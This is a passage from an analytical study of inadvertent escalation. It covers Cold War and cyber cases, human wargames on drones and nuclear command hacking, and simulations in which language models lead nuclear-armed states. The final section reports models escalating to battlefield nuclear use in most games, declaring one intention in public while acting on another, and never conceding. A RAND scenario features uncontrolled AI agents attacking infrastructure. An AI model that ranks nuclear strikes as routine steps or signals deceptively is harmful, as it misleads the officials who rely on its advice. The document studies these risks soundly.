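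The Korean War supports all five links, although the second takes an unexpected form. American leaders had been told where the threshold was but didn't believe it, so telling a rival about a threshold may not be enough. RAND accepts that such a case lies between inadvertent and deliberate escalation, since officials considered the risk but badly underrated it. The evidence for the fourth link is clearer, because Peng warned that American forces on the Yalu could find an excuse to attack China at any time, whatever London and Washington promised. No new weapon played a part, so Korea is evidence about misjudged thresholds but not about technology.

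Thresholds also moved in later crises. OODA Loop's *What Does the Nuclear Age Teach Us About Managing Escalation?* summarises a RAND study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Chinese-Soviet border conflict of 1969 and the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96. The study found that leaders may change how much they value a target, and how they view the enemy's intentions, as a conflict develops. They may also be slow to notice that a crisis has begun, and so miss early signals.

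### Hunting Soviet missile submarines

In the 1980s the US Navy planned to send attack submarines far into northern waters at the start of a conventional war with the Soviet Union. The Soviet navy kept many of its missile submarines there, protected by other submarines, ships and aircraft. The US plan was part of the campaign that Posen feared would convince Moscow it was losing its second-strike capability.

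Soviet leaders had good reason to keep quiet about that fear. As RAND remarks, an American political scientist could easily publish a warning that the Soviet deterrent was vulnerable, but it was unthinkable for Moscow to say so. The second link, the rival's ignorance, is therefore more plausible for nuclear forces than for almost anything else a state might want to protect.

But the Navy knew it would be threatening something important to the Soviet Union. Its Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, called for an aggressive campaign against all Soviet submarines, including those with ballistic missiles. The planners hoped that sinking them would shift the nuclear balance and help persuade Moscow to end the war, and they thought the Soviet Union would tolerate the attacks. If they had been wrong, the result would have been more like Korea than like a commander unknowingly crossing a threshold.

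That war never came, so nobody knows what Moscow would have done. A smaller encounter during the Cuban missile crisis came closer to a test. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but Soviet submariners later said it had not reached them. The Americans didn't know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Accounts from the crew differ on how close the captain came to ordering its use, but B-59 surfaced without firing anything.

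If the more alarming accounts are right, the Americans misjudged first what the submarine carried and then what its crew would understand. Escalation then stopped only at the last step, aboard a submarine that had lost contact with Moscow.

Uncrewed underwater vehicles could bring the problem back in another form. Acton notes that a state may be unable to tell whether an enemy is hunting its attack submarines, its missile submarines or both, and considers this risk especially acute with these vehicles.

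### From spy planes to satellites

Thresholds have also risen without causing a crisis. In 1956 American U-2 aircraft began photographing the Soviet Union from a height its air defences could not reach. The Soviet government protested that the flights violated its territory. On 1 May 1960 it finally shot one down and captured the pilot. A summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later, when President Eisenhower would not apologise.

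That August, the United States recovered the first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The Soviet Union objected to this as well, and in 1962 proposed a UN declaration condemning spying from space. It began launching its own photographic satellites the same year, and dropped the demand in 1963. By 1972 the two governments had promised in their first nuclear arms agreements not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which in practice meant mainly satellites.

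Several things made satellites easier to accept. Moscow had set the precedent itself in 1957, when Sputnik crossed the United States without an American protest. A satellite had no crew and stayed above national airspace, a difference in kind of the sort Schelling thought rivals could recognise. Moscow also had no good way to shoot one down at first, and once it had its own satellites, it stood to lose from a ban.

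Soviet tolerance did not extend to aircraft doing the same job. In October 1962, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. How the photographs were taken mattered as much as what they showed, which supports the idea that a new technology can move a threshold even when an act's purpose stays the same.

The change was safe for two reasons. It raised the threshold, so missing it would only have made Washington too cautious. It also happened in public, through speeches and drafts at the UN, so Washington could follow it. Neither reason would hold if AI made satellites good enough to target mobile launchers and a government privately stopped tolerating the satellites.

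### Cyber operations since 2007

In spring 2007, floods of internet traffic disrupted the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and government offices during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial. Estonia belongs to NATO, but the alliance did not treat the episode as an armed attack. Governments have mostly shown the same restraint since. The United States answered North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures with sanctions. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya caused damage that the White House later estimated at about $10 billion. The United States and its allies blamed Russian military intelligence, and the United States again responded with sanctions, along with criminal charges.

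Iran did not respond with military force to the physical damage from Stuxnet. Some cyber operations have drawn a military response, though. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

With cyber operations, the chain usually breaks at the fifth link, when the victim takes offence but doesn't retaliate. Cyber operations seldom kill anyone, and Mazarr and colleagues list human casualties among the factors that create an urge to escalate. The victim may also take months to identify the attacker, by which time the anger has cooled. Or it can keep the attack secret, much as the Soviet and American governments hid from the public that their pilots were fighting each other in the Korean War. The political scientist Austin Carson argues that such "backstage" conflict spares leaders from public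 demands to retaliate.

This is good evidence that governments tolerate the cyber operations rivals have actually carried out, but weaker evidence that they would tolerate larger ones, because attackers choose targets partly by guessing what the victim will accept. An attacker might also wrongly conclude from this record that any cyber operation is safe. In the earlier worked example, this corresponds to State A raising its estimate of a threshold that has not moved.

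### Working just below American thresholds

Some states study a rival's thresholds so that they can press against them. *Stretching and Exploiting Thresholds for High-Order War* (Connable, Campbell and Madden, 2016) describes how Russia, China and Iran did this to the United States. In its terms, a state exploits a threshold when it takes advantage of a rival that can't enforce the threshold or has misjudged it, and stretches a threshold when it applies pressure until the threshold moves. Russia took Crimea with covert action, limited military incursions and propaganda. China declared control over airspace beyond its recognised boundaries, and Iran used covert action, investment and religious influence in Iraq. In each case the United States had made clear that it had interests at stake, and then responded hesitantly.

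Connable and colleagues attribute this partly to American strategists who still think of escalation as a ladder with fixed rungs, and partly to the number of places where a global power has to watch for unspoken thresholds. They say the other side stretched thresholds carefully in some cases and recklessly, though successfully, in others.

Their examples support the first link, since American thresholds apparently rose under pressure, and count against the second, since the states applying that pressure could see the results. But they chose the three cases partly for their importance to American foreign policy, and all three ended well for the challenger. By contrast, al-Qaeda misjudged how much force the United States would use against it in the early 2000s. Israel's leaders wrongly believed that their limited fighting with Egypt around 1970 had established an unspoken threshold for full-scale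 war, and Egypt surprised them by attacking in 1973.

A threshold that has risen can also fall again. A state that has got away with ten small moves has good reason to expect to get away with an eleventh, and may not know that a new government or a recent humiliation has made its rival less tolerant.

### Whether new technology was the cause

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge used three Cold War cases to test whether new technologies cause escalation that would otherwise not have happened. The results largely cast doubt on technology as an independent, primary cause. It was more often an intervening variable, meaning that it helped turn another cause, such as a government's aims or choice of strategy, into escalation. Technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely enough to cause it alone.

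The submarine plans fit this description. Quiet submarines and good sonar made it possible to hunt Soviet missile submarines near their bases, but the Navy chose to do it. Satellites fit too, because their cameras would probably have caused more trouble if the Soviet Union had gained nothing from accepting them. Kroenig similarly thinks recent research too often considers technology and nuclear strategy without enough attention to the political setting.

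Trinkunas and Lin disagree, arguing in the introduction to Texas National Security Review's 2026 collection *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that technologies developed since the Cold War have undermined the usual assumptions about rationality and deterrence. Some of these technologies, they argue, may achieve effects once reserved for nuclear weapons. Talmadge's evidence can't settle the disagreement, because it concerns what earlier technologies did and their claim is about what newer ones may do. But her evidence does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to cause escalation between states that have no other reason to escalate.

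Talmadge's finding is easy to overstate. A necessary cause still matters even if it isn't sufficient, because the escalation doesn't occur without it. Her finding also concerns escalation during wars, whereas AI might move a threshold years before a war starts. And Talmadge considers inadvertent nuclear escalation plausible. In separate work on China, she concludes that a conventional war with the United States could give Beijing good reason to fear for its nuclear forces, and that limited nuclear escalation might then look to Beijing like its least bad option.

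### Are wars ever accidents?

Very few wars have begun without a political leader's authorisation. In *Wars Are Not Accidents* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Erik Lin-Greenberg uses this record to argue that leaders have much more control over escalation than theories of inadvertent war allow. In 1962, Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's approval, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. States also deliberately limit their own attacks, for example by destroying a drone but sparing crewed aircraft, or by warning the other side so that it can prepare, as Iran did before it fired on Israel in April 2024. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) similarly say that a military mishap may be a pretext for a war but not its cause.

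This is a strong objection to the idea that states simply stumble into war, but a weaker one to the argument about thresholds, in which the last step is a decision. Beijing's leaders argued for days before choosing war in Korea, a war that Washington did not want. A deliberate choice can also rest on a false belief. In August 1964, American warships reported an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that, as RAND notes, never took place. President Johnson bombed North Vietnam in response, and Congress authorised him to use force.

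The Foreign Affairs article also includes an example of the problem it plays down. When Israel attacked Iran's embassy compound in Damascus in April 2024, Israeli officials expected minor retaliation, but Iran launched hundreds of missiles and drones. The article treats what followed as a success for restraint, and the two countries did avoid full-scale war that month. But the misjudgement helped lead Iran to begin attacking Israel directly, after previously leaving such attacks to its allies.

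Even a rare failure matters between nuclear powers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each serious crisis between them has a 1% chance of ending in a war that neither side wanted. The chance of at least one such war in thirty crises is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Thirty crises without such a war would also prove less than they seem to. Even if the risk were 10% per crisis, there would be a 4% chance of that record, so it would only make risks well above 10% hard to believe.

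### What a few cases can show

Historians have only a handful of crises between nuclear powers to study, and no major wars between such powers. RAND's study of the 1962, 1969 and 1995–96 crises does not claim that its three cases are representative. The choice of cases can mislead in both directions. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* warns that analysts who study only wars and ignore the disputes that states settle will misjudge their rivals. Korea became the standard example because it went wrong. For every such case, there may be dozens of misjudged thresholds that nobody remembers because the offended government let the matter drop.

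Hindsight makes thresholds look more definite than they were. In the 1950s, Western scholars mainly attributed China's entry into the Korean War to Stalin. From 1960 most blamed the American crossing of the 38th parallel, and after the archives began to open, others stressed Mao's revolutionary ambitions. Each explanation would have led to a different conclusion about what the United States should have noticed, and Kim's account may also be revised.

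Governments also conceal the episodes that would be most useful to study. The nuclear torpedo on B-59 became widely known only in 2002. In November 1983, parts of the Soviet armed forces went on alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, which some in Moscow may have mistaken for preparation for a real attack. Lin-Greenberg counts this as another case in which commanders wisely held back. A 1990 American intelligence review, secret until 2015, also found that they were right not to respond, but that they had acted on instinct, without knowing how alarmed the Soviet side might be. Historians still dispute how great the danger was.

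## Wargames and surveys with human participants

Wargame designers can give several teams the same invented crisis, change one detail for some of them, and compare what the teams decide. Historians can't rerun the Cuban missile crisis this way to see how Kennedy would have reacted if the U-2 shot down over Cuba had carried no pilot. Designers can also listen to the players argue, whereas governments often keep such discussions secret for decades.

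### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) starts from this contrast. The two incidents can't show that the pilot made the difference, because Russia may have been angrier simply at losing a second aircraft. A wargame can test the pilot's effect by holding everything else constant.

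Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. The games took place at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017, according to an earlier account, *Game of Drones* (2019). Each team played a planning cell in a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia, which has a border dispute with an American ally, shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. The wreckage falls on Katunia's side of the border. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard.

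All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike. Two planned to hit Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. None of the drone teams recommended a strike. They preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, a higher state of alert or a show of force near the border.

Seven teams are too few for most statistical tests, but the split would be unlikely by chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen to strike anyway, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, of putting exactly those three in the crewed group.

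The teams that lost a drone joked about it. One player asked where to bury the survivors, and that player's team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But three of these four teams worried that a weak response would invite more attacks, which was more concern than Lin-Greenberg had expected. Players who had lost a crew spoke more angrily, though they too spent most of their time on how to prevent the next attack. They also tried to limit the damage they did. One team chose to bomb hangars to avoid casualties. Another chose to attack a single missile site, overruling an Air Force cyber officer who wanted to position forces first and use them only if Katunia's behaviour didn't change.

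As a check, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar scenario. They chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone. The survey also varied what happened to the pilot, and officers still wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft when the pilot had been rescued. They seem to have seen losing a crewed aircraft as different in kind from losing a drone, even when nobody died.

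This is the best evidence that a threshold rises when a machine takes a person's place. It concerns the fifth link in the argument, the decision to respond, and depends on conditions that a rival could easily miss. A Predator costs about $4 million, and players called it mostly disposable. One officer said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft, they could have sent special forces or bombed the wreckage. Another team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, and planned to escort later drones with fighter jets, which would put pilots back in danger. If Katunia concluded from the first mild response that it could attack any American drone without serious retaliation, it would overestimate the threshold for a response to a second attack.

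Katunia might well be tempted to shoot down drones. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in a further wargame were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. Drones may therefore make each incident less dangerous but incidents more common, which is the same trade-off as in the earlier calculation about State A's patrol boats.

### When machines fight and people die

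Yuna Wong, lead author of RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), describes the study's wargame in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. Players lost machines repeatedly during the game. The designers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

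Junichi Fukuda, in an article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, gives an account of the moves.

| Move | What followed |
|---|---|
| The United States hacks a Chinese aircraft carrier and cuts it off from China's central AI decision-support system | Little changes, because the carrier is not very modern |
| The United States and Japan hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy | China watches |
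| China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The American side sees no point in it, and the blockade fails |
| China uses submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sinks | The United States and Japan send anti-submarine forces |
| China shoots down their uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft | They sink a Chinese submarine with its crew, the first deaths of the game |
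| China fires missiles at both fleets, causing casualties | The fleets withdraw, and China declares victory |

The game stopped there, but the American side said it would next have considered attacking China's carriers. Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterwards.

In the wargame, the United States and Japan mostly kept humans in charge of decisions and put machines at the front. China left many decisions to AI but still had crews at sea. According to Fukuda, RAND judged the American and Japanese arrangement less likely to lead to escalation than China's, because people can reconsider a decision and losing a machine matters less than losing a crew.

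Players also misread each other's signals. The one-ship blockade may have made sense to the Chinese AI, but the Americans couldn't tell what it was meant to achieve. RAND found that players changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to show resolve. A ship on full autonomy is a kind of threat, since its captain may not be able to stop it from firing back. But a software setting is hard to see from outside, and China responded to the autonomous missile defences only by observing.

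RAND attributed the inadvertent escalation to the speed of autonomous systems, but the moves Fukuda describes point at least as much to a misjudged threshold. Attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft probably looked low-risk to China because they killed nobody. The United States and Japan tolerated some of them, then decided the behaviour had become unacceptable and sank a crewed submarine. This fits the third link, in which a rival crosses a threshold that it believed was higher. It also fits Lin-Greenberg's expectation that repeated attacks on drones would eventually bring a stronger response.

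A single game can't show how often such a crisis would escalate. RAND also had no matching game without autonomous systems, so we don't know whether human crews would have avoided the same escalation. The game is useful because it shows that a crisis can escalate this way. Wong quotes Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people can't list the things that have not occurred to them, and hardly anyone would have thought of a blockade by one destroyer before the game.

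In the wargame, the United States and Japan kept humans in charge. This left the initiative to China, which mostly decided when the conflict would escalate. A commander might conclude that it is better to delegate more to AI, which should worry anyone who hopes that militaries will choose the calmer option of human control.

RAND also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's results. A crewed ship is a more convincing warning than a drone because an attack on a crew brings a forceful response, whereas a drone's owner can tolerate its loss. But RAND's players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment to an ally, so allies and enemies may interpret the same substitution differently.

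### Access to a rival's nuclear command system

The largest of these studies, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), was about cyber weapons. It used the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seizes a disputed region. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

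The researchers varied whether teams had a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system and stop it from launching, and whether they learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. The two handouts described the hack in nearly identical words, as having a high probability of success and an unknown duration.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
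|---|---|---|
| Access to the neighbour's system | 41% | 21% |
| Access, and a weakness in its own system | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness in its own system | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team chose to use nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only nine of the 97 teams that played the second did. In one team, colleagues "impeached" a head of state who had pushed for it. Six of the nine teams that chose nuclear use included a nuclear expert, compared with about half of all teams. Nine teams are too few to show that experts make nuclear use more likely, but there is no sign that having an expert made teams more restrained.

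No team with only a weakness used nuclear weapons, and many players on these teams said that the weakness made them more cautious. Some doubted that their weapons would work. Many theorists would have expected these teams to be the most dangerous, since they might lose their weapons unless they used them. The result supports Kroenig and Massa, who called "use it or lose it" a false dilemma.

Teams' confidence in their own access did more harm than fear about their own weakness. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with access and no weakness used their access, as did 92% of those with both. More than 30% of the teams without any access still wrote a hacking attack into their plans. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario discussed counterforce, meaning attempts to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks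 such as air strikes, and four left hacking out.

The most telling result for the argument about unnoticed thresholds is that players saw this kind of attack very differently depending on whether they were carrying it out or defending against it. Many who carried it out described it as less escalatory because it was covert and perhaps deniable. But one team defending against it gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked its command system. Another planned to announce that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, could retaliate on their own authority after a nuclear attack, or if the country was losing the war. The same team built its plan around hacking the neighbour's system, though it had no access to that system.

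If two such teams had played each other, one would have crossed the other's nuclear threshold with a move it considered discreet. Each team played alone against a written scenario, so Schneider and colleagues found the conditions for the second and third links but couldn't observe inadvertent escalation between teams. The team that delegated its launch authority planned to tell the neighbour, which would help. If a team automated its response quietly, the neighbour would learn of the change only by triggering it.

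No condition in this game concerned AI, but some players responded to a cyber weakness by automating nuclear launch, which is one way that AI could come to control a threshold. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful to test the worst case. They say such a weapon would be unlikely to exist unless a state had built a highly centralised system with few backups. Schneider (2026) argues that centralised command and information-processing nodes make a network efficient but can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while complexity and entanglement increase the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. A state that ran all its warning data through one AI system would create such a centralised node.

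### Facing a rival whose AI is a mystery

CSIS tested the effects of AI more directly in *Algorithmic Stability*. In early 2023 it ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had to defend an ally against Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. Purple followed a script that escalated from a crisis to limited strikes and then to large conventional attacks, including some on Green's early-warning radars.

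Both groups faced a rival that used AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of how advanced the rival's AI was, and the other was told only that its extent was unknown. CSIS found no significant difference in the overall forcefulness of their first responses, the parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack or the nuclear risk they expected. It takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But the comparison measures only the effect of knowing about a rival's AI. Measuring the effect of AI itself would require a group with no AI at all, which CSIS lists among the improvements it would like to make.

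The second link depends on that narrower question. After the large conventional attacks, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes. Those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional response, which they described as escalating to de-escalate. The difference was statistically significant. In the first round, too, the uninformed group chose more medium-strength actions (60% of its choices, against 36% for the informed group), partly to test what Purple could do. CSIS warns that probing a rival's AI to reduce uncertainty could become a new source of inadvertent escalation.

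The evidence is fragile. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and only the one on conventional responses was statistically significant. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

The players' discussions are more informative than the statistics. Some players wanted to avoid attacking Purple's large data hubs, because these often share a site with civilian energy and telecommunications equipment and Purple might think an attack on them was aimed at its population. Others feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software with old information, and that the software would then give Purple's leaders worse advice. Both groups wanted more surveillance, but recognised that Purple's AI might mistake the extra flights for preparations to attack. Theorists had predicted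 these misreadings, and the players, who were experienced officials, thought of them unprompted. In a real crisis, that awareness would offer some protection if officials kept it in mind under pressure to act. In the game, players decided that the surveillance justified the risk.

### Whom to blame when machines attack

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which unidentified attackers hijack vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The participants play the president's senior national security advisers and have to recommend a response before anyone knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls.

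RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025 with a total of 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials. What they recommended depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise in time to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
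- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before it spread.

The United States can't prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. In this scenario, China had done nothing. If the president had acted on the first theory in the first week, American forces would have moved against a country that was itself a likely victim, and China would have seen a mobilisation that its own conduct couldn't explain. Participants also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. This scenario shows the most dangerous form of the fourth link, in which the offended state misreads the intent behind an act.

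Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants suspected China or how strongly, so the exercise does not measure how likely that mistake is. Participants did look for ways to avoid it. They identified steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They asked for a faster way to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing to be set up before any crisis.

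The exercise bears on whether people are less eager to retaliate when a machine is blamed. Once these participants learned that nobody controlled the agents, they treated a possible enemy as a partner, which is a much larger change than a slightly milder response. But they learned this because the scenario confirmed it. In reality, a government would be more likely to hear this explanation from the suspect.

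State B's shore battery is a harder case. Its software sinks A's boat by mistake, and B apologises and blames the software. Lin-Greenberg's officers judged attacks on machines, and RAND's advisers judged machines under nobody's control. Neither group had to decide whether to believe a rival that blamed its own weapon. A survey could test this by describing the same sinking to every participant and varying the explanation: a commander's order, a proven malfunction, or a malfunction that B claims but can't prove. The third explanation matters most because a real government would probably face it.

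### Does uncertainty make players cautious?

The studies' results differ most clearly on how uncertainty affects players. In the game run by Schneider and colleagues, players who doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work became more restrained, but in the CSIS exercise, players who didn't know how their rival used AI eventually hit it harder. The earlier worked example, in which State A keeps a wider margin when it is less sure of State B's threshold, fits the first result but not the second.

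One explanation is that the players were uncertain about different things. A cabinet that doubts its own weapons has less to fight with, whereas one that doesn't understand its rival may want to destroy whatever the rival could use next. This roughly matches the CSIS game, in which uninformed players preferred to attack Purple's weapons, while informed ones preferred to disrupt its decision-making. Timing may also matter. The CSIS players chose the stronger response only after large attacks on their own country, when they already believed they were at war and staying well below Purple's threshold no longer seemed possible.

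If this is right, uncertainty about a rival's AI is fairly safe early in a crisis and more dangerous once fighting has begun. That would limit the case for vague thresholds, because the caution they encourage might disappear when a state needs it most. But the explanation combines two studies with different players, weapons and rules, and neither was designed to test it.

### What a game can test

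Players know that nobody will die. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short timelines may make them take more risks than they would in office, in which case games exaggerate escalation. Games can also understate it, because a player who has lost an imaginary crew feels less anger than a president who has to telephone the crew's families, and has no voters demanding revenge. Comparisons between teams suffer less from these biases, because both groups play under the same artificial conditions. The conclusion that losing a drone provokes a weaker response than losing a crew is therefore safer than the conclusion that no American commander would ever strike over a drone.

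Most of these games also had no human playing the opponent. Lin-Greenberg and Schneider's team used written scenarios, CSIS scripted the rival, and nobody played China in RAND's exercise on rogue AI. This makes the results comparable, but it leaves out the part of the five-link argument that most needs testing, in which one side's threshold changes and the other side doesn't know.

A game could test the effect of an unnoticed change. Two teams would play State A and State B. Between rounds, B's players would privately learn that their island now holds secret missiles, and in half of the games A's players would also be told. The designers would then record how often A crossed a limit that B had written down beforehand, and how B responded. If the earlier invented figures were right (a 64% chance of crossing in ignorance and 5% with knowledge), about a dozen games of each type would usually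 be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference in forceful responses (16% against about 1%) would take around seventy of each. Because so many games are needed, researchers have so far learned more from them about how people reason than about how often they escalate. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and funders to pay for more experimental games on AI and nuclear decisions now, while the results could still influence policy.

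The choice of players is harder to fix. War on the Rocks points out that wargames produce data about people, whose tolerance for risk depends on their careers and culture. Lin-Greenberg's survey sampled American officers, RAND's rogue-AI exercise used people from the American policy world, and CSIS says it wants more players from outside the United States. In the game about nuclear command systems, 29% of players were not American, but Schneider and colleagues leave the comparison of cultures to later research. These studies therefore can't show where Chinese or Russian officials would set their thresholds for escalation, or whether they would treat a lost drone as lightly as an American planning cell did. An American officer who wrongly assumed that they would might escalate a crisis inadvertently.

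## Simulations in which language models play the states

When language models play both sides of a wargame, researchers can run hundreds of games in a few hours. The results describe models, so they can't show where an American or Chinese leader's escalation thresholds lie. They still matter for those thresholds because officials have begun to ask models for advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a staff officer who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The answer depends partly on which responses the model ranks as moderate, and the commander may see only the options the model lists.

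*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises don't cover the analysis those humans receive. Suppose State B's leaders used to answer an armed patrol boat with a protest, and their new software lists a warning shot first among the standard responses. B's threshold may fall without any leader deciding to lower it, and State A can't see the list.

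### Payne's tournament

In the best-known early study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Fujimoto and Benz note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare.

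*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 matches.

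On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then declared an intention in public and chose an action in private. The action did not have to match the declared intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder. Each option had a number, which the models did not see.

| Value | Options |
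|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return of all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 to 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

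The side that chose the higher value generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the match. Nine matches had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had a winning lead by the deadline, the side with more territory won, but half of these twelve matches ended well before then.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even an alert, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

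### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2 changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. The highest escalation level it reached in each game had a median of 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward without using them) in open-ended games and 900 in deadline games. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight deadline games. Claude's median was about 850 in both.

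The deadline may not be the only cause of the escalation, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. One briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate time pressure from the rest of the scenario. The mildest of the four deadline scenarios was a contest over mineral rights, in which neither side's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 and 725 in that scenario, compared with 725 to 1000 in the other three. A deadline with a winner-take-all prize therefore seems to have been enough for limited nuclear use, and the more frightening briefings probably led the model to escalate further.

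Accidents also inflated the figures. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents in Payne's tournament could only escalate, happened 46 times, and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both wars count towards GPT-5.2's median of 900, although it had chosen 950 in one and 725 in the other. Replacing the two accidents with those choices lowers the median to about 790. That is still far above 175, so the main finding holds, but the results no longer support the claim that GPT-5.2 was willing to start an all-out nuclear war, because only Gemini chose one deliberately, and only once.

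No model chose an option below zero. The most accommodating choice any model made, returning to the starting positions, accounted for about 7% of actions. Payne suggests that the models may have learned in training to escalate but not to give in, or that their reasoning treats any concession as ruinous to a state's reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game's rules discouraged concessions. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, several briefings warned that the state would lose its allies or its standing if it backed down, and nothing in the scoring rewarded a peaceful settlement. Human leaders who concede often get something in return, such as a lifted blockade or a promise not to invade, but the game had no way to offer this.

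### Where the models placed the nuclear threshold

At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats against cities. In their written reasoning, the models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a difference in kind, but this seldom stopped them from taking it. Their effective firebreak was higher, between striking military targets and destroying cities. Claude escalated to exactly 850 ten times and never went on to 1000.

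A model like this could place the most important threshold at a different point than its user does. A president may see any nuclear explosion as the start of a new kind of war, while the president's software ranks a small one as a controlled step between a large offensive and a serious threat. If the staffs on both sides relied on such rankings, each might also expect the other to react calmly to a small nuclear strike.

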